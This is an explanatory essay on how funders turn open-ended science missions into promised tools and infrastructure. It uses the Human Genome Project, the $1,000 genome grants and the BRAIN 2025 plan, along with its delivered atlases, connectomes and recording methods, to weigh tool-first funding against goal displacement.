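# Turning open-ended science missions into tool and infrastructure building

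## What it means to give an open-ended mission a deliverable

An open-ended research mission, such as "understand the brain", is a goal with no agreed test of completion. Neuroscientists can learn a great deal about how neurons signal or how memories form, but nobody can name the result that would complete the mission. Programme managers who face such a goal often reframe it as a promise to build something, such as instruments, datasets, software or a shared facility. The United States reframed its brain research in a plan called BRAIN 2025, and the European Union's Human Brain Project left behind a platform called EBRAINS.

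Every few years a funder has to decide whether to renew a programme, so it needs to tell success from failure. Without a defined endpoint, ten years of progress and ten years of drift can look much the same in an annual report, since both produce publications, newly trained scientists and a plausible case for more time. The managers of the Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, could measure their progress towards a specific target, the order of the 3 billion chemical letters in human DNA. They declared the project complete in April 2003, with 99% of the gene-containing regions read at fewer than one error per 10,000 letters, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute's announcement, *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003).

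AI alignment is another field with no test for when its goal has been met. It aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. A developer can show that a model passed a given set of tests, but the model may behave differently in a situation nobody tried, and the next model will need checking again. Funders and research groups have turned to tools here too, including software for looking inside neural networks and methods for proving that a system meets a written specification. Neuroscience studies a brain that will be much the same in twenty years, but AI developers replace their models within months, so an alignment tool that arrives late may suit only a system that nobody runs any more.

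### What counts as a deliverable

A deliverable is a product with a specification, an owner, a due date and a test of whether the owner has supplied it. A goal such as "better microscopes" has no specification, so almost any microscope would satisfy it. Even a precise design needs an owner, because otherwise nobody is responsible for building it. Without a due date, the owner can delay indefinitely, and without a test, the owner judges its own success.

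The products are mostly tools or research infrastructure. A tool is an instrument, method, reagent (a prepared chemical or biological substance) or piece of software that lets researchers measure, change or analyse something. Research infrastructure is a shared facility or service, such as a database or a computing centre, that someone keeps running for users outside the team that built it. A team can disband after handing over a tool, but the owner of infrastructure has to keep providing it, with staff and funding, for as long as it has users.

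NHGRI's *Human Genome Project Goals* is a table that lists the project's targets, most of them with a result and a date. The project aimed to map 100,000 SNPs, which are single-letter differences between people's genomes, and had mapped 3.7 million by February 2003. It also aimed to be able to sequence 500 million letters a year at under 25 cents per finished letter. By November 2002 it could sequence more than 1,400 million a year at under 9 cents.

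Unlike the other goals, the one for "functional analysis", the study of what genes do, had no number attached. It was to "develop genomic-scale technologies", and NHGRI listed four laboratory technologies, dated between 1994 and 2002, as the result. The part of the project that came closest to studying what the genome does therefore reported tools rather than findings about function.

Even sequencing the letters of the genome required a definition of "finished", and the 2003 standard allowed gaps wherever existing technology could not read the DNA reliably. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*, a fact sheet from 2024, puts the 2003 sequence at 92% of the whole genome. A different consortium filled the remaining gaps only in March 2022. The project's leaders had still met their specification, because it had set out in advance what they could leave out. They could therefore report to the US Congress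 that they had finished more than two years ahead of schedule and had spent $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, against a forecast of about $3 billion.

### From the causes of disease to a $1,000 genome

What NHGRI did next shows a reframing step by step.

1. The mission was to use the human genome to uncover the causes of disease and find new ways to prevent and treat it. Nobody can say when that work will be complete.
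2. The missing capability was affordable sequencing. Researchers looking for inherited causes of common diseases want to compare many people's genomes, and in early 2004 a single genome of mammalian size cost $10 million to $50 million, as NIH, the US National Institutes of Health and NHGRI's parent body, wrote in its call for grant applications. At the lower price, sequencing 1,000 people would have cost $10 billion.
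3. The tool specification was a technology that could produce a genome of the same quality for at least a hundred times less. The ultimate figure was $1,000, a ten-thousandfold cut that NIH hoped to see within ten years, according to The Scientist's *NIH offers $1000 genome grant*.
4. The milestone, meaning an intermediate result with a target date, was a $100,000 genome within about five years.
5. The budget line was more than $38 million in grants, which NHGRI (2004) announced that October. Eleven teams took on the $100,000 genome and seven the $1,000 one.

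Each grant then had its own smaller promises. In NHGRI's *Advanced Sequencing Technology Awards 2004* (2004), for instance, Steven Benner of the University of Florida promised to deliver particular versions of an enzyme that copies DNA, for a method called sequencing by synthesis. A funder can check whether an enzyme has arrived, but nobody could have held Benner to a promise to explain diabetes.

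By a later round of grants, NHGRI had awarded $83 million since 2004. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell below $100,000 in 2009, roughly on schedule, and was less than $40,000 by September 2010, as Bio-IT World's *NHGRI Announces $1,000 Genome Grants* (2010) reported. That was still up to forty times the $1,000 target, with a little over three of the programme's ten years left.

Each of these steps is reasonable, and together they narrow the goal a great deal. Anyone can check the price of a genome, but it doesn't show whether anybody has found a cause of heart disease. NHGRI linked the two through forecasts. It expected that at $100,000 per genome researchers would sequence hundreds or even thousands of people in a study, and that at $1,000 doctors could use a patient's genome in routine care. A grantee could meet every contractual milestone even if both forecasts were wrong.

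### The argument for building tools first

The physicist Freeman Dyson wrote in 1996 that major scientific advances "usually result from new tools rather than from new doctrines". MacTutor's *Freeman Dyson*, a page in a history of mathematics archive, attributes the line to the *American Mathematical Monthly*. He expanded on this in a talk in honour of the mathematician George Green, which Rickard excerpts in *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions*. Dyson counted about twenty revolutions over five hundred years that came from tools and only seven from concepts. His two main examples of tools were the telescope and X-ray diffraction, the technique used to discover DNA's structure.

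Dyson's count is weak evidence because he gave no full list and drew his twenty cases from tools that had worked. He did not say how many instruments of the same period failed, which a funder would want to know before backing a new one.

Dyson wrote that a revolution in concepts serves "to explain old things in new ways", while one that starts from tools serves "to discover new things that have to be explained". He added that physicists had been better at discovering than at explaining. This makes it awkward to cite him in support of a programme whose mission is to understand something, because on his account new tools reveal things that somebody still has to explain.

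The other favourite quotation comes from the molecular biologist Sydney Brenner: science advances through new techniques, then discoveries, then ideas, "probably in that order". In *Life sentences*, Brenner (2002) traced the remark and found that he had said something slightly different. His notes for a talk in Basel in March 1980 describe an "interplay" among the three, in "order of decreasing importance". *Nature* left out both phrases when it reported the meeting that June. Without them, the remark reads like a schedule in which ideas can wait for techniques. Brenner's ranking is a reason to fund techniques, but because the three act on one another, it doesn't support a plan that postpones ideas until the techniques are ready.

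Many people can also use a tool at once, including people who disagree about the theory. The genome project's leaders agreed in Bermuda in 1996 that sequencing centres would automatically and quickly release every assembled stretch of 2,000 letters or more to the public, so outsiders could start work years before the project ended. NHGRI counted fewer than 100 known human disease genes in 1990 and more than 1,400 by April 2003. It did not separate out the discoveries that depended on the project's data, so the rise may well overstate the project's share, but it does show that researchers were making discoveries while the project was still under way.

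A tool can also survive the failure of the theory its builders believed. *History, Philosophy, and the Central Metaphor* (Galison, 1988) argues that instrument makers in physics have their own traditions, including journals and a trade in parts and designs, and that these often continue unbroken while theories change. Galison compares the history of physics to a brick wall with staggered joints, where a crack in one row does not run straight through the next. This gives funders some protection, because a good microscope still works after the hypothesis that justified buying it has failed.

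The insurance has limits because, as Galison noted, instruments are never wholly free of theory. If a dataset sorts cells into the wrong categories, everyone who uses it will inherit the mistake. Galison also didn't think that tools always come first. Experimenters made the first high-temperature superconductors even though theory counted so strongly against the idea that some had to hide the work from their bosses. In the 1980s, theorists pursued string theory with no clear prospect of an experiment. The order varies from one period to the next, so people who fix it in advance for a programme are guessing which kind of period they are in.

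### The argument against

The main worry is goal displacement, in which an organisation comes to treat a means as an end. The sociologist Robert Merton described it in 1938 in *Social Structure and Anomie*, writing of groups in which "activities originally conceived as instrumental are transmuted into ends in themselves". His later work on bureaucracy traced how this happens with rules. Officials who are neither lazy nor dishonest can begin by following a rule because it serves a purpose, then come to value compliance for its own sake, until "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value" and the office can no longer adjust when circumstances change.

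A milestone can take the place of Merton's rule. Managers report milestones because they have no way to report understanding. Reviewers score the reports, renewals depend on the scores, and people who deliver get promoted. If a scientist proposes after five years to stop work on a tool because a different question is now more interesting, everyone will see the missed milestone, but the reporting form has no space for the benefit of the change.

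Output measures cause trouble even where everyone remembers the purpose, because a specific target draws effort away from whatever it leaves out. A target in dollars per genome rewards cheaper chemistry and faster machines, but not working out what a sequence means. If interpretation turns out to be the harder problem, the programme can meet its target while making little progress on the mission.

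Some critics object to tools and datasets that answer no particular question, but NHGRI defends them. It counts the genome project, which tested no hypothesis, as proof that "production-oriented, discovery-driven" research can pay off. Brenner was less sure. In the same Basel talk that tool builders like to quote, he worried that young biologists saw parts of their subject where "material resources and command of logistics" counted for more than ingenuity. When he reprinted the passage in 2002, he added, "Anybody for a large-scale genome-sequencing project?" Sandwalk's *In the Words of Sydney Brenner* (2008) quotes another remark, in which he called the mass gathering of data an "orgy of fact extraction" that had created "a debt of theory".

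Dyson, one of the two scientists people quote most readily in favour of tools, also had doubts about the kind of large, scheduled programme that now promises them. According to Kirkus Reviews, his book *Imagined Worlds* makes a case for small science and argues that huge projects with deadlines set by politicians cannot develop naturally.

Brenner's image of a debt points to the two sides' disagreement over whether researchers lack data or ideas. If researchers have a clear question but lack the means to answer it, a new tool is worth building. If they already have more data than they can explain, another tool adds to the debt. The case for cheaper genome sequencing was strong because anyone could calculate that price was an obstacle. At $100,000 a genome, the sequencing bill for that 1,000-person study falls from $10 billion to $100 million. Neuroscientists have no similar calculation for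 brain science, and they can reasonably disagree about whether they are short of measurements or ideas.

Refusing to promise deliverables is also risky, because a programme that offers only understanding can drift for a decade without missing a deadline that would reveal the problem. An organisation can also meet its targets and still talk about its purpose. Francis Collins, who led the genome project, said on the day of its completion that this "should not be viewed as an end in itself". NHGRI set out a programme of research on disease to follow, and also announced a new target, the $1,000 genome. An observer in 2003 could not have known from these statements whether the institute was still pursuing its mission or was now just producing one deliverable after another. They would have had to see what people later did with the tools.

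### Four questions for each case

1. Did the programme supply the deliverable? The answer comes from comparing the product with the original specification and date. A specification that somebody rewrote along the way deserves a second look, since loosening the test is the cheapest way to pass it.

2. Do outsiders use it? Outsiders are people who neither built the tool nor depend on the builders for money. Registered accounts and downloads are weak evidence, because they record curiosity as well as work. Repeated use is better, and so is a user's willingness to pay.

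3. Has that use advanced the original question? This is a matter of downstream use, meaning research by others that relies on the tool and bears on the mission. It is the hardest of the four to answer. Results may take ten years to appear, and researchers might have reached some of them without the tool. A "no" after three years therefore means much less than a "no" after fifteen.

4. Did the programme keep, postpone or drop the original goal in writing? Founding plans, later work programmes and final reports usually survive, so anyone can compare them. A funder that drops a goal openly has made a decision, and critics can argue with it. Where the goal just fades from later documents and no one records a decision, goal displacement is the more likely explanation.

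## The BRAIN 2025 plan: understanding the brain as a list of tools

The American plan for brain research began as a proposal for one enormous measurement. In September 2011, the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste of Columbia University told a small meeting at an English country house that researchers should develop technology to record "every spike from every neuron" in a neural circuit. A spike is the electrical pulse with which a neuron signals, and a circuit is a set of connected neurons. *The Origins of the BRAIN Initiative* (Yuste, 2017) reports that several people objected that the project was impossible, too expensive, or would produce more data than they could handle. George Church, one of the pioneers of the Human Genome Project, answered that critics had said the same about the genome. That evening, Yuste, Church and three others drafted a proposal for a "Brain Activity Map" on the genome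 project's scale.

Yuste wanted so much data because he thought that brain function emerges from large groups of neurons firing together. To him, studying neurons singly was like watching a television screen one pixel at a time, a comparison he took from Francis Crick. The group's published case, *The Brain Activity Map Project and the Challenge of Functional Connectomics* (2012), starts from the same premise. *Neural Circuit Mapping Project* (Yuste, Alivisatos and colleagues, 2012) states a larger ultimate goal, which was to record all the activity of every neuron in the brain simultaneously.

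In March 2013, Alivisatos and ten colleagues called the proposal "essentially a technology-building research program" (Alivisatos, 2013). They expected to monitor or control tens of thousands of neurons within five years and at least ten times as many by year 10. By year 15 they hoped to observe a million, enough for the whole brain of a zebrafish or several areas of a mouse's cortex. Their three goals were to record most or all of the neurons in a circuit, to control each one individually, and to understand what the circuit does. They planned to pursue the third goal mainly by giving every interested researcher access to the methods and data.

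Tom Kalil, an official in the White House science office, took up the idea. Yuste remembers Kalil asking at a meeting in August 2012 why nobody could cure schizophrenia, and whether those present might be remembered as "the generation that solved the brain". Kalil wanted a solution, but the scientists were proposing to build instruments. President Obama's launch of the BRAIN Initiative on 2 April 2013 included both aims. He spoke of understanding how people think, learn and remember, and the initiative's full name is Brain Research through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies.

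### From announcement to plan

NIH asked a working group of scientists to turn the announcement into a plan with deliverables, timelines and costs. Cornelia Bargmann of Rockefeller University and William Newsome of Stanford chaired it. Yuste's statement that none of the originators took part is true of the five who drafted the first proposal, but three of the eleven people who wrote the March 2013 article (Karl Deisseroth, John Donoghue and Terrence Sejnowski) were members.

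The group's work took fourteen months and included four workshops and an open meeting at the Society for Neuroscience, according to *The BRAIN Initiative* (Jorgenson, Newsome and colleagues, 2015). Before the group had finished deciding what the tools were for, NIH had already opened its first grant competitions. It based the calls for applications on the group's interim report of September 2013 and asked for tools to visualise the brain in action.

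NIH published the final plan, *BRAIN 2025*, on 5 June 2014. Yuste recognised its main goals as his own. He noted the working group's additions, which included maps of the brain's cells and wiring, more research on humans, and a goal of applying the new technologies to particular scientific problems. The group kept the tools but was "agnostic" about his theory of emergence, which had first justified them.

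The plan has seven goals. For each, the working group set out an objective, deliverables, scientific questions, and milestones, with most milestones split between years 1–5 and years 6–10.

| Goal | Example of what the working group asked for |
|---|---|
| 1. Cell types | Genetic access to at least 200 types of cell in the mouse brain |
| 2. Circuit maps | MRI scans that resolve 0.1 cubic millimetres of human brain, against 2 to 8 in 2014 |
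| 3. Recording activity | Methods to record from complete networks of neurons over long periods |
| 4. Changing activity | Independent control of 100 cells in year 6, 1,000 in year 7 and 10,000 in year 8 |
| 5. Theory and data analysis | Methods to analyse 100,000 to 1 million neurons recorded at once |
| 6. Human neuroscience | Implants that can both record from the brain and stimulate it |
| 7. Combining the methods | "Optical helmets" that record and alter neural activity in a freely moving animal |

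Some of the milestones are easy to check, such as whether an experimenter can control 10,000 cells independently in year 8. For others, the group just put a date on part of the original mission. The five-year milestones for goal 5 include "a detailed understanding of the circuit and plasticity mechanisms" behind different forms of learning (plasticity is the ability of connections between neurons to change). They also include a mechanistic account of how the brain starts, controls and stops a movement. Nobody could say in year 5 whether a programme had met either milestone, because the group didn't specify how detailed the understanding had to be.

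### The census of cell types

Goal 1 is the part of the plan most like the genome project. A mouse brain has roughly 100 million neurons and a human brain roughly 100 billion, and these neurons differ in shape, chemistry, electrical behaviour and connections. The working group wanted a census, or "parts list", of neurons and of glia, the brain's other main class of cells. It also wanted experimental access, meaning the ability to put a label, a sensor or a switch into one type of cell without affecting its neighbours.

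For the first five years, the milestones were to:

- agree on the criteria that define a cell type;
- complete the census in two regions, perhaps the retina and spinal cord, and make a preliminary one in at least four others;
- increase the speed and scale of the work tenfold;
- begin a census in other species, including non-human primates and humans;
- produce antibodies that identify cell types across species, and more genetic tools for reaching the types in the first regions;
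- create or contribute to a public, searchable database;
- develop ways to reach a cell type without altering an animal's inheritable DNA, and better ways to measure many properties of a cell together.

For years 6 to 10 they were to:

- produce a "first draft" census of all the major regions of the mouse brain;
- provide genetic access to at least 200 mouse cell types, with full coverage of certain regions;
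- produce a census of selected regions in non-human primates and humans;
- aim optical imaging, and the control of neurons with light, at chosen cell types in several mammals, including non-human primates;
- show in principle that a treatment can target one cell type in humans.

This is a much better specification than "understand the brain", and it later received substantial funding. *The NIH BRAIN Initiative* describes a Cell Census Network, launched in 2017, with a planned $250 million over five years.

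The cell-type census was specified more loosely than the genome project. Everyone agreed in advance what a letter of DNA was, but neuroscientists had no agreed definition of a cell type. Agreeing on one was therefore a milestone, and the working group expected to keep updating its definitions as data came in. Two teams could look at the same retina and report different totals because one splits types more finely, so whether the census is complete depends on a decision that researchers make partway through it. The group also acknowledged that genome laboratories had all used the same standardised sequencing technology, while cell-type laboratories used many methods, most of them unstandardised. It left open whether independent laboratories, a consortium or regional institutes would do the work.

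The working group suggested starting with the retina, partly because researchers had made more progress there than anywhere else. It therefore had the best chance of being completed within three to five years and could serve as "a flagship project". The group also considered other factors, including each region's relevance to disease and how many laboratories studied it. But how soon researchers can finish a region has little to do with how much studying it will teach them about memory or thought.

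The group listed five scientific questions beside the deliverables. The census would directly help answer the first, how many cell types there are. Another question, which has no milestone, was how finely researchers need to divide cells into types to understand a given circuit. This matters because the answer could show that 200 types are too few, or far more than needed.

### Tools first, discoveries later

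The working group divided its ten-year plan into two phases. The first, fiscal years 2016 to 2020, would focus on developing and validating technology. The second, 2021 to 2025, would shift the emphasis to combining the technologies and using them to make discoveries. The group expected some discovery in the first phase and continued tool building in the second, but predicted that "the most serious scientific advances" would come after the technologies had proved effective.

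That prediction is about what comes first, and Brenner's "interplay" of techniques, discoveries and ideas gives some reason to doubt such claims. The group based it on how tools mature. The first genetically encoded calcium indicator, a protein that lights up when a neuron is active, appeared in 1997. A much improved version, GCaMP6, followed in 2012 after about five years of concentrated effort costing around $10 million. The basic method was the same, but researchers could now use it for far more. The group thought that turning a first demonstration into a dependable product needed its own support, and that better support could bring some research forward by decades. One successful indicator can't show how often such investments succeed, but it does explain why a funder might pay people to improve a tool that already works.

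NIH had committed $40 million to BRAIN for fiscal 2014 and planned $100 million for 2015. The working group asked for funding to rise to $400 million a year by 2020 and then stay at $500 million a year until 2025. The second phase, when discovery was supposed to take priority, would therefore cost $2.5 billion, compared with less than $2 billion for the first. The group estimated that the whole programme might come to about 5% of NIH's spending on brain research.

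The group had done no detailed cost analysis and based these rough estimates on the cost of comparable programmes. It called them "extremely optimistic" because taking a single new stimulating or recording device for humans through regulatory approval might cost $100 million or $200 million, which the request didn't cover. The group also assumed that the money would be new. If Congress funded the initiative by cutting other brain research, there might be fewer laboratories able to use the tools once they were built.

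### How a grant call keeps applicants to tools

Laboratories encounter a plan this broad through calls for applications, which determine what they can propose. NIH's *BRAIN Initiative*, a March 2023 call for new ways to record and alter neural activity, required applicants to test their technology in living animals, but the experiments had to demonstrate what the technology could do "rather than advancing the state of biological knowledge". NIH would not review projects that were mainly about biological mechanisms or disease.

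In exchange, the call did not require preliminary data, and NIH accepted that the work might be high-risk. Applicants did have to describe the best existing technology as a benchmark for their own and name the experimental barrier that the new tool would remove. With that benchmark and a maximum of three years per project, each award came close to being a deliverable in the full sense.

The restriction makes sense if reviewers would otherwise prefer a project with an exciting hypothesis to one that makes an electrode more reliable. But neuroscientists often learn what a tool needs to do by using it to pursue a question, and under these rules the question can't be the main purpose of the grant. The call allowed for some of this by expecting teams to refine their tools during specific experiments.

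By the original timetable, March 2023 was well into the discovery phase. NIH reissued the call in September 2024, and NJIT's *BRAIN Initiative*, the university's copy of the new version, has the same sentence about biological knowledge. This alone doesn't show that NIH got stuck in the first phase, because the working group had always expected tool development to continue, and the 2023 call sent people who wanted to study circuits to a separate list of grants. That call also offered only $10 million a year, about 2% of what the working group had requested for each year of the discovery phase. Still, a scientist whose idea was half tool and half biology would have had to decide which half to call the main one.

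### Data without theory

The critics' main complaint was that neuroscientists were short of ideas. Tim Verstynen, quoted in The Dish's *Neuroscience’s Big Data Problem* (2013), made this point within weeks of Obama's launch. He argued that the genome project was useful because biologists already knew how DNA codes for proteins and could use the map once they had it, whereas neuroscientists were "still learning how to drive our cars". This is a good reply to Church. The genome project's success shows that a huge measurement can be feasible, but its results were useful quickly because biologists already had a theory to interpret them. Scientific American's *What’s Wrong with the Brain Activity Map Proposal* similarly objects to recording every neuron as a goal. It likens the slogan to "climb every mountain" and argues that researchers first need to know where the next firm foothold is.

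Five weeks after *BRAIN 2025* came out, the psychologist Gary Marcus asked in The New York Times whether anyone would ever figure out how the brain works (*The Trouble With Brain Science*, 2014). In the text reprinted by the Deccan Herald, he credited the American project for its tools but complained that too little of the money in either the American or the European project went towards closing the conceptual gap. He warned that "amassing data is only a start". For example, he wrote that nobody knew whether a person's memory of a single word is stored in individual neurons or in sets of them, or how a set of neurons could hold it. Prospect's *Are we living in the age of the brain* quotes him on the same gap and criticises neuroscientists who expect theory to emerge from the data once they have enough.

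Marcus's example partly supports the other side, because recording many neurons at once is an obvious way to investigate a choice between single neurons and sets of neurons. Yuste would say that neuroscience already has such theories. Donald Hebb proposed in the 1940s that connected neurons form assemblies, and in 1982 John Hopfield gave a mathematical model of how networks could settle into stable patterns that store memories. Yuste hoped the new recordings would test such models rigorously, and he accepted that the models might turn out to be "just plain wrong". So the dispute is partly about whether the existing theories are definite enough to test. Better recordings can decide between theories that predict different patterns of activity, but recording more neurons won't help much if a theory doesn't predict a particular pattern, which was closer to what worried Marcus.

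The working group had anticipated the criticism. Goal 5 is to find general principles of how the brain codes and processes information, and the group wanted theorists involved from the design stage of experiments. A theorist can help decide how many neurons to record, over how many trials, and whether the animal's task is complex enough to reveal anything. A model can also test a hypothesis for consistency hundreds of times faster than an experiment can, although only the experiment can show whether a brain works that way. The group recommended incentives for departments to hire theorists, and study sections (NIH's panels of grant reviewers) that would value theory in its own right, since there was "a widespread sense" that the existing ones didn't.

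This is a real answer, but a fair amount of goal 5 also consists of tools. The goal is officially to produce conceptual foundations "through development of new theoretical and data analysis tools", and many of its milestones are methods for sorting, compressing and combining large datasets. Anyone analysing a million neurons needs those methods, but they are mostly for handling data that the other goals would produce, whereas Marcus was asking for ideas about what data to collect.

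### Whether the plan swapped understanding for tools

On paper, BRAIN 2025 kept understanding the brain as its aim. It said its focus was "not on technology per se" but on using tools to gain fundamental insight into the nervous system. It described goal 7, which combines the methods from the other six, as the one that best captured its vision, and said the initiative's most important outcome would be "a comprehensive, mechanistic understanding of mental function". It proposed that NIH judge success first by whether researchers could get the new tools and data, later by whether they used them, and in the long run by scientific and medical advances.

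The milestones are more specific about tools than about understanding the brain. BRAIN 2025 lists six examples of combined technologies for the first five years of goal 7, such as mapping a circuit's wiring after recording its activity. For applying those technologies to fundamental questions, it gives only a general period of years 1 to 10 and refers readers to the end of the document. That section covers perception, emotion, cognition, memory and action. It includes good questions about each, such as how the brain combines sight, sound and touch into the perception of a particular person, but sets no dates for answering them and no tests of whether they have been answered. A manager using the plan could report precisely on progress in controlling cells, but would have no specific milestones for reporting progress in understanding memory.

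The plan therefore openly postponed understanding to a second phase with a set starting date, and it scheduled the tools in much more detail than the discoveries. That choice is defensible because nobody can predict when a discovery will happen, but it leaves the second phase vulnerable to the goal displacement that Merton described.

The working group warned that the milestones were "very ambitious" and that it didn't expect the initiative to meet them all in time. It said new discoveries might make some of them less important, and parts of the plan would probably be obsolete within several years. The group asked future leaders to judge each project by its "overall scientific momentum", and wanted a scientific advisory board to keep the plan up to date. This safeguard lets scientists abandon a tool for a better question, but it also gives managers an excuse for missing targets.

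NIH still organises its funding calls around the seven goals. The web page that lists them, *Priority Areas*, repeats the working group's explanations of the first six almost word for word. Goal 5 now has the heading "Theory & Data Analysis Tools". For goal 7, the page keeps the aim of discovering how neural activity becomes cognition, emotion, perception and action, but leaves out the sentence that called a mechanistic understanding of mental function the most important outcome. An editor may have cut that sentence only to shorten the page.

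## What the BRAIN Initiative has delivered since 2014

The ten years covered by BRAIN 2025 ended in September 2025, with the US government's fiscal year. By then neuroscientists had a first census of the cells in the whole mouse brain and a complete wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain, and they had recorded a million neurons at once. It is much harder to say how far they had got in understanding memory or thought. Meanwhile, the NIH programme's annual budget had fallen by more than half in two years.

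The name makes it hard to assign credit for these results. NIH runs a programme called the BRAIN Initiative, but the White House used the same name for an alliance of NIH, the National Science Foundation, military and intelligence research agencies, and private partners. A result can therefore count as the initiative's even if NIH paid for little of it.

### The cell census

The census of cell types is the clearest example of the initiative delivering what it promised. The working group had suggested the retina as a flagship, but the Cell Census Network began with the primary motor cortex, a region that helps control movement. In 2021 it published a catalogue of that region's cells in mice, marmosets and humans, followed in 2023 by one for the whole mouse brain.

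*A High-Resolution Transcriptomic and Spatial Atlas of Cell Types in the Whole Mouse Brain* (Yao et al., 2023) lists the brain's cell types and maps where each type is found, by matching two datasets. For the first, Yao and colleagues separated brain tissue into single cells and read which genes were active in each of about 7 million cells, of which about 4 million passed their quality checks. Separating the cells destroys the information about where each one sat, so for the second dataset they labelled the products of selected genes in thin slices of brain and located about 4.3 million cells under a microscope.

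The atlas groups cells into 34 classes, which are divided into 338 subclasses, then 1,201 supertypes and finally 5,322 clusters. It offers these four levels of detail because there is no agreed definition of a cell type. That is sensible, but it doesn't show how finely a researcher needs to divide the cells to explain a particular circuit, because two clusters with different active genes may do the same job.

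*Transcriptomic Diversity of Cell Types Across the Adult Human Brain* (Siletti et al., 2023) covers more than 3 million cell nuclei from about 100 places in the brains of three donors, and groups them into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters. This went beyond the plan, which had asked only for a census of selected human regions. However, three donors are too few to show how much brains vary from person to person.

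NIH's BRAIN grants supported both atlases. The Allen Institute, a private research organisation in Seattle, led the mouse study. It had published an atlas of gene activity in the mouse brain in 2006, years before the initiative. Without it, neuroscientists would probably still have made some version of the census, but more slowly and with less agreement between laboratories about methods.

The harder half of goal 1 was experimental access to chosen cell types. *A Suite of Enhancer AAVs and Transgenic Mouse Lines for Genetic Access to Cortical Cell Types* (Ben-Simon et al., 2025) reports tests of more than 1,000 versions of a harmless virus, each carrying a stretch of DNA meant to switch on its cargo only in certain cells. The resulting collection reaches most of the cell subclasses in the mouse cortex. The milestone was access to at least 200 cell types across the brain. Whether this and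 similar collections meet it depends on which of the atlas's four levels of classification counts as a type.

### Two wiring maps

A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons. To make one, researchers cut a piece of brain into extremely thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and use software to trace every neuron from one image to the next. The software makes mistakes, so people have to check the tracings.

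In October 2024 a consortium called FlyWire published the connectome, or wiring diagram, of an adult female fruit fly's brain. *Neuronal Wiring Diagram of an Adult Brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024) reports 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. It estimates that checking the connectome took 33 person-years. NIH's BRAIN grants paid for much of the work, but the consortium started from images that the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, had already produced at its Janelia campus. British funders supported much of the naming and classifying of cells.

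The mouse map had a different main funder, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, though NIH also contributed. IARPA's MICrONS programme cost about $100 million and aimed to improve machine learning by studying the cortex. *Functional Connectomics Spanning Multiple Areas of Mouse Visual Cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) recorded about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos, then sliced and imaged the same cubic millimetre of brain, which contained more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. Researchers could then compare what a neuron responded to with what it was connected to. They have checked only some of the tracings by hand, so the map is much less complete than the fly's.

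Researchers have already used the MICrONS data to test whether neurons with similar responses tend to connect to one another, as evidence from small samples had suggested. *Functional Connectomics Reveals General Wiring Rule in Mouse Visual Cortex* (Ding et al., 2025) examined this across layers and areas of the cortex. To check that neurons weren't connecting just because they were neighbours, it compared connected pairs with pairs that came close enough to connect but hadn't. Similar neurons were still more likely to connect. This would have been very hard to establish without the dataset, though it does not explain what the cortex does with the arrangement.

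A mouse brain has a volume of roughly 500 cubic millimetres, so MICrONS mapped about a five-hundredth of it. In 2023 NIH committed $150 million over five years to BRAIN CONNECTS, a programme that is developing ways to map whole mouse brains and, in less detail, the brains of larger animals.

### Recording neurons and controlling them

The best-known recording tool of the period is Neuropixels, a silicon probe thinner than a hair with 960 recording sites along a one-centimetre shank. *Fully Integrated Silicon Probes for High-Density Recording of Neural Activity* (Jun et al., 2017) describes using two of these probes to record more than 700 neurons at once in an awake mouse. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the Allen Institute and two British charities, Wellcome and the Gatsby Foundation, paid for the first version, and NIH's BRAIN grants helped fund later ones. Listing Neuropixels among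 the initiative's products therefore credits BRAIN with a tool that mostly private funders started.

NIH has a better claim to light beads microscopy, which Demas and colleagues (2021) described in *High-Speed, Cortex-Wide Volumetric Recording of Neuroactivity at Cellular Resolution Using Light Beads Microscopy*. They split each laser pulse into a column of spots at different depths and recorded more than a million neurons in a mouse's cortex. Alivisatos and colleagues had hoped in 2013 to observe a million neurons within fifteen years, so this was early. But the microscope scanned the whole volume only about twice a second, and a neuron can fire many times between scans. Recording a million neurons at this speed is easier than Yuste's original goal, which was to record every spike from every neuron.

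Control of neurons lagged behind the plan, which scheduled independent control of 10,000 cells for year 8. The laser systems of the early 2020s typically drove tens or hundreds of chosen neurons in a mouse. Even these smaller numbers were enough to affect behaviour. In *Cortical Layer-Specific Critical Dynamics Triggering Perception*, Marshel and colleagues (2019) trained mice to distinguish stripes at two angles, then used light to switch on neurons that normally respond to one of them. The mice behaved as if they had seen those stripes. The programme could therefore miss this milestone badly while neuroscientists still got one of the results it was meant to enable, which supports the working group's advice to judge projects by more than their targets.

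### The discovery phase

Before the discovery phase was due to start in 2021, NIH asked a second group, chaired by Catherine Dulac of Harvard and John Maunsell of the University of Chicago, to review progress. Its report, *The BRAIN Initiative 2.0* (2019), kept the seven goals and suggested adjustments to each. It also proposed several large projects, including an atlas of human brain cells, a connectome of the mouse brain, and a collection of tools for reaching particular cell types in several species.

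These ideas became the initiative's biggest commitments. In 2022 NIH announced about $500 million over five years for the human atlas, under the BRAIN Initiative Cell Atlas Network, a successor to the Cell Census Network. The atlas and BRAIN CONNECTS together will receive about $130 million a year if NIH spreads the money evenly. The discovery phase therefore opened with two new rounds of mapping. The maps are useful, but committing this much to five-year mapping projects leaves less money to follow up what the first maps revealed.

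NIH also paid for discovery, including studies of how circuits work, from its first BRAIN grants in 2014. One of the largest recent examples is a study by the International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories that all train mice on the same task, in which the mouse turns a wheel to move a striped patch from one side of a screen to the centre. *A Brain-Wide Map of Neural Activity During Complex Behaviour* (2025) reports recordings of 621,733 neurons from 139 mice in 12 laboratories, made with 699 insertions of Neuropixels probes. Signals about the patch appeared in a limited set of brain areas, but activity related to the coming movement appeared in almost all of them. NIH, Wellcome and the Simons Foundation funded the project, and some of its members had helped to develop the probes.

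This is the kind of result the plan was meant to produce, since nobody could have made the comparison with the tools of 2014. It also fits Dyson's description of a tool-driven revolution, because it revealed something new to explain. If nearly every part of the brain carries signals about an action, researchers have to work out which parts cause the action and which only receive information about it.

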